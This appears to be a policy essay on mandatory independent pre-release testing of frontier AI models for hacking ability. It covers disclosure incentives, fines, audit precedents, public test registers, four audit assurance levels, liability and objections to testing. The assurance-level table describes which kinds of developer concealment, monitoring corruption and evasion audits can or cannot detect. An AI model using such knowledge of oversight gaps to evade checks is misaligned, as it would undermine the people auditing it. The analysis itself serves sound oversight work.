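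If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume each had the average score, 50, and every developer above 50 would gain by disclosing. Those still silent would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would disclose too. This would continue until only a developer at 0 had nothing to gain. Nearly every developer would therefore disclose, and buyers would assume that any silent one had scored 0.

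Now suppose disclosure costs 10, so a developer with score x earns x − 10 by disclosing. If everyone below x stays silent, a silent developer earns the average of that group, x/2. The two payoffs are equal at x = 20. A developer at 30 earns 20 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent, while a developer at 15 earns 5 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent. Developers below 20, the bottom fifth, therefore stay silent. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody would disclose.

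### Why a missing test costs a developer so little

Several of these assumptions don't hold for model cards, most importantly the assumption that buyers care fully about what the seller might hide. Most buyers of a cyber-capable model are not the people whose networks an attacker would break into with it. If buyers' willingness to pay rises by only half a point for each point of safety, the cut-off in the example moves from 20 to 40. If it rises by only a tenth of a point, even a perfectly safe developer would gain just 5 by disclosing, at a cost of 10, so no developer would disclose.

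Silence can also have an innocent explanation. In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when some sellers have no evidence to disclose and buyers cannot tell which ones. On the same scale, if disclosure is free again and half of all developers have no result, developers with results below about 41 can hide among those with none. Anthropic's omission of UK AISI from the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 is hard to interpret for this reason. A request from the White House, a pause in outside cyber tests and a wish to avoid scrutiny would each have produced the same model card.

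The theory also assumes that the developer already has the test result. In practice, the developer decides whether to let an outsider test the model, and one that expects bad news can decline. A law that forced developers to publish every outside result but did not require outside tests would make declining more attractive.

Finally, readers have to notice that something is missing. In a study published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game that had simple, known rules. Players who received no information were not suspicious enough of the players who had withheld it. Omissions are much harder to notice in a long technical model card than in a game like this.

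Public opinion alone is therefore unlikely to make developers seek outside tests. It would work better if every model card had to state plainly when no outside test was done, and better still if developers faced consequences for skipping one.

### What a fine has to outweigh

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 11 minutes of revenue at that rate.

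The fine is better compared with what a company gains by skipping the test. Suppose an outside test would delay a release by four weeks, and the new model would raise revenue by 5%. Skipping the test would then bring in about $180 million of extra revenue. Revenue is not profit, and some customers would have bought later, but even if only a tenth of that sum were a gain, it would be 18 times the fine. Such a fine might not deter a company that cared only about money, even if the state won every case.

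Three per cent of the May run rate is about $1.4 billion. In the same example, a fine of that size would deter the company if it saw at least a 13% chance of having to pay. But the European Union calculates the percentage from worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below a fast-growing company's current run rate. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for American legislation, would also scale penalties with global revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

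Delay may deter a developer more than a fine would. In the example, each day that an authority held back the next model would cost the company about $6.4 million. When Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A regulator that could delay a company's next model would not need to work out the right fine.

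### Outside checks on accounts, cars and aircraft

Other industries have had outside examiners for decades. The table describes American practice.

| Field | Who pays the examiner | Who can stop a release | A documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The audited company | The auditor can refuse a clean opinion, and the securities regulator can block a sale of new shares | Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001 |
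| Car crash tests | Taxpayers for government tests, insurers for those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Nobody before sale, since makers certify their own cars, but the government can order a recall | Makers strengthened the side of the car that the institute tested |
| Aircraft certification | Taxpayers fund the regulator, but makers pay the employees who do delegated checks | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes that killed 346 people |

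In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so a critical audit would have put both fees at risk. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a business partner, as an embedded evaluator carries the kind of risk Congress was trying to remove.

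Crash testers avoid this problem because they can usually buy the car from a dealer. An AI tester can do the same only after release. Crash tests also show that makers who know the test may improve only what it measures. In 2016, the insurers' institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. A developer could likewise train a model to refuse the requests in a familiar set of tests without training it to refuse similar ones.

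The 737 MAX shows that the power to block releases is not sufficient. The FAA had that power, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In 2020, a congressional investigation concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The Decoder reports that Amodei has held up the FAA as a model for AI. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results would have the same weakness as the FAA's system.

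### A required explanation and a public register

The easiest reform would be to add a standard statement to the model card. The developer would report whether an outsider had tested the bare model for hacking ability, who did so, on which version, and when the testing finished. If no outsider had, the developer would have to explain why. British listed companies have followed a similar rule, "comply or explain", since the Cadbury report on corporate governance in 1992. The European Union's code of practice already applies a version of it, but signatories explain themselves to regulators, not the public.

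A company could answer with an empty phrase, such as "no suitable tester was available". Even that would be better than silence, because testers could contradict it. UK AISI could reply that it had offered to test the model, and California could treat a knowingly false explanation as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. With Mythos 5.1, the public learned part of the story from the institute. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute's September letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. A required explanation would have put that fact, and the reason for it, in the model card on the day of release.

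A public register would go further by recording tests when they begin. In medicine, leading journals have refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register at the outset, which makes it harder to quietly abandon a disappointing trial. An AI register would list the model version, the tester, the dates, and whether the safeguards were on. It could identify the version by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights change.

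Nobody can learn anything useful about a model's weights from their hash, but customers could not calculate the hash of a model that runs on a company's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to check that the model on sale is the one they examined. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights are the same, and a developer can make a classifier less strict without changing them.

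Governments may object that a register would expose secret testing. The register could leave out the findings and delay naming a government tester, but delaying the name would also delay public scrutiny. The register has no prominent backer, though in a coalition letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen call for evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". New York's new AI office could probably require both the statement and the register.

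### Audits in four grades

An accurate test of one model can still mislead people if they treat the part that was tested as the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine Claude Fable 5.1 thoroughly and learn little about the risk from the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Or a company might secure its product well but its stored weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

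They therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. They estimated the costs themselves, and the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions and the option to switch classifiers off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
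| AAL-2 | Months at least, with grey-box access, test logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, careless practice, and gaps between policy and conduct | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
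| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research.

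Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that, in three weeks of API access, the auditor found no evidence that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That is weak reassurance for a model near its developer's top threshold, because AAL-1 lacks the sophisticated elicitation often needed to tell whether such a model is dangerous. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests and check whether the company had followed its own release procedure.

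The levels also help when a company withholds information. In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works much better for auditors, because an auditor knows what the company withheld and has the expertise to judge whether its excuse is plausible.

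Cost is a poor objection to AAL-2 for the largest companies, since $1 million is about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Time is a better objection, because OpenAI's last two Astra releases were 75 days apart and an auditor could not complete a months-long audit before each one. The auditor would have to work inside the company continuously and examine each new model during development.

Another worry is that companies choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, like the one Congress created after Enron. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Under Anthropic's framework, agencies would rate evaluators, and the highest-rated ones would be assigned to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would largely prevent a company from choosing a lenient evaluator.

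The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards a month later, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls described so far are meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly, not to limit how much the models help a human attacker.

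### Power to hold back a release

Anthropic argues that "self-assessment is not enough" and that governments ultimately need a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The obligations in its framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each company would regularly have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review that also assessed the company's redactions.

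A government agency could act if a required evaluation was missing or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Remedies would include fines, a ban on further releases until the company corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

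The framework has a gap, because "regularly" does not mean before every release. A company could have an evaluator review its risk report in March, then launch a much stronger hacking model in May without another review. Amodei has since outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, and the government could block models in certain circumstances.

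The coalition that wrote to the Senate also wants mandatory independent audits, with standards set by the government rather than the companies. Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". On the right, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

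Some suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But the plan's thresholds would exempt most start-ups, so it looks less like an attempt to burden them. The thresholds would also exempt a small company with an exceptionally good hacking model. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense than one based on computing power.

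A weaker version of mandatory testing would require the American centre to evaluate every frontier model before release but give it no power to stop one. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises this design because the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. With an annual budget of $10 million, the centre might miss many deadlines, and companies would learn to wait for them to pass.

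### Liability and insurance

After an attack, a victim could also sue the developer for negligence and argue that a careful company would have had such a model tested. The Institute for Security and Technology describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for the other obligations. Anthropic also opposes immunity for companies that comply with safety rules. Such immunity would give companies a strong reason to keep any required test minimal, because passing it would be enough to defeat a lawsuit.

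A victim who sued the developer would have difficulty proving that the attacker used this model, that another model would not have worked as well, and that an outside test would have changed the release. A court might also hold the attacker solely responsible. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, and victims have a 10% chance of winning full compensation. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million, so liability would make it take into account only a tenth of the harm.

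Legislators could raise that share by requiring developers to keep usage logs for courts, or by making a company that skipped testing prove that a test would have made no difference. Neither would help much with open models, since the developer has no logs from a copy on an attacker's machine.

Insurance could put financial pressure on developers before an attack happens. An insurer that would have to pay for an attack has a reason to demand an outside test before it offers cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. But insurers have little data for setting prices, and one model could cause thousands of claims at once, so they might refuse cover altogether. That would put pressure on developers only if customers or the law required insurance.

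### Protection for independent researchers

Researchers outside the official testing programmes can examine any model they can buy access to, but probing it for dangerous abilities may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or threaten legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to punish good-faith research. Brundage and colleagues support targeted legal protections for auditors who follow established good practice.

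An attacker could pose as a researcher to gain protection. Limiting protection to people who report flaws privately and don't touch anyone else's systems would exclude most attackers, and such protection need not require a company to switch off its safeguards. These researchers could find jailbreaks that official testers missed and check some of a model card's claims, but they could not replace an early test of the model without its safeguards.

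### The standards UK AISI has promised

On 30 November 2026, the British government published a letter from UK AISI's directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The directors warned there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. According to Inc. Russia, the institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards in the coming weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated AI research, and risk management.

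The government wants other countries to adopt similar principles. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts among four "guardrails" that Burnham hopes the G20 will agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. He has also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation.

The letter is mainly about AI that helps build its successors, so the standards may contain little on hacking. They will also be voluntary, and UK AISI has no power to approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* notes. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has already asked the government whether voluntary commitments are still enough. Westminster Brief records that when an MP raised the same issue, a minister pointed to existing rules on how people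 use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Neither would require a developer to let the institute test a model.

A voluntary standard can still be enforced indirectly. Courts could use it as evidence of what a careful developer does, insurers could make it a condition of cover, and government departments could refuse to buy from companies that ignored it. The standard would have to be specific for this to work. A court could judge much more easily whether a developer had met a requirement to "finish an outside test of the bare model before release" than one to "engage with outside experts".

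### The case against mandatory testing

Delaying releases would hurt defenders, because the best hacking models are also the best at finding flaws. OpenAI's search turned up 588 previously unknown exploitable flaws in Linux. British officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government now fixes identified weaknesses in about eight days, down from 50. If a new model could find a flaw on its first day, a four-week test would leave that flaw open for 36 days instead of eight. Attackers with other tools would keep working during the test. Burnham told Parliament that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

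This argument is strong against keeping a model from everyone until testing ends, but weaker against a staged release, in which vetted defenders use the model while outsiders test it, before the general public gets access. Developers already restrict their strongest hacking models in this way. The rule would need a clear limit on how many customers could count as vetted, or a company could call an ordinary launch an early stage.

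Opponents also fear political control, because a government that can block a dangerous model can also block one from a company it dislikes, or favour a company it likes. The American record gives them good reason. Even before the White House finalised its unpublished testing framework, Hess (2026) questioned in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether it was truly voluntary. The administration then asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

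But the government did all this without a testing law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could limit officials more than private requests do. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court for any remedy and should be able to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. These limits would make abuse harder, though an official could still seriously harm a company by working slowly.

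A third objection is that the law would not reach foreign developers. President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and help China catch up. If American companies waited four weeks before each release while foreign developers published untested weights, the rule would restrain the companies most willing to cooperate. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a four-week wait would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. That would be a real loss, but American companies would stay ahead unless the delays accumulated.

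Amodei proposes protecting the lead by tightening export controls on chips. That would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, and it would not affect weights that are already public. Governments can test foreign open models themselves, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but they cannot make a foreign developer wait for the result. Mandatory domestic testing would therefore address only part of the danger, which is a reason to invest in defence as well.

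The shortage of qualified testers is easier to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released a major model every 75 days, testers would face about 24 releases a year. If each test took four weeks, two full-time teams could just keep up, testing only for hacking. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated AAL-1 prices, the work would cost $7 million to $15 million a year. The companies could easily afford this, but it might consume the American centre's entire budget.

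More money would not immediately produce enough qualified testers. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and testers would also need cyber ranges difficult enough for the newest models. If a law made testing compulsory before enough good testers were available, weak firms could end up doing the work, and a pass from a superficial test might reassure the public more than an admission that nobody had tested the model. Legislators could start with the few models that their developers place at the top cyber threshold and extend the duty as the number of testers grows.

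They would also have to decide what happens when a tester misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model freely, it gains by causing delays. If it must wait indefinitely, an understaffed or hostile agency can stop a release by doing nothing. One compromise could be to let the developer release the model only to vetted customers, with a public note that the test is unfinished. Defenders would get the model, the developer would earn some revenue, and both the developer and the agency would still have a reason to finish the test.
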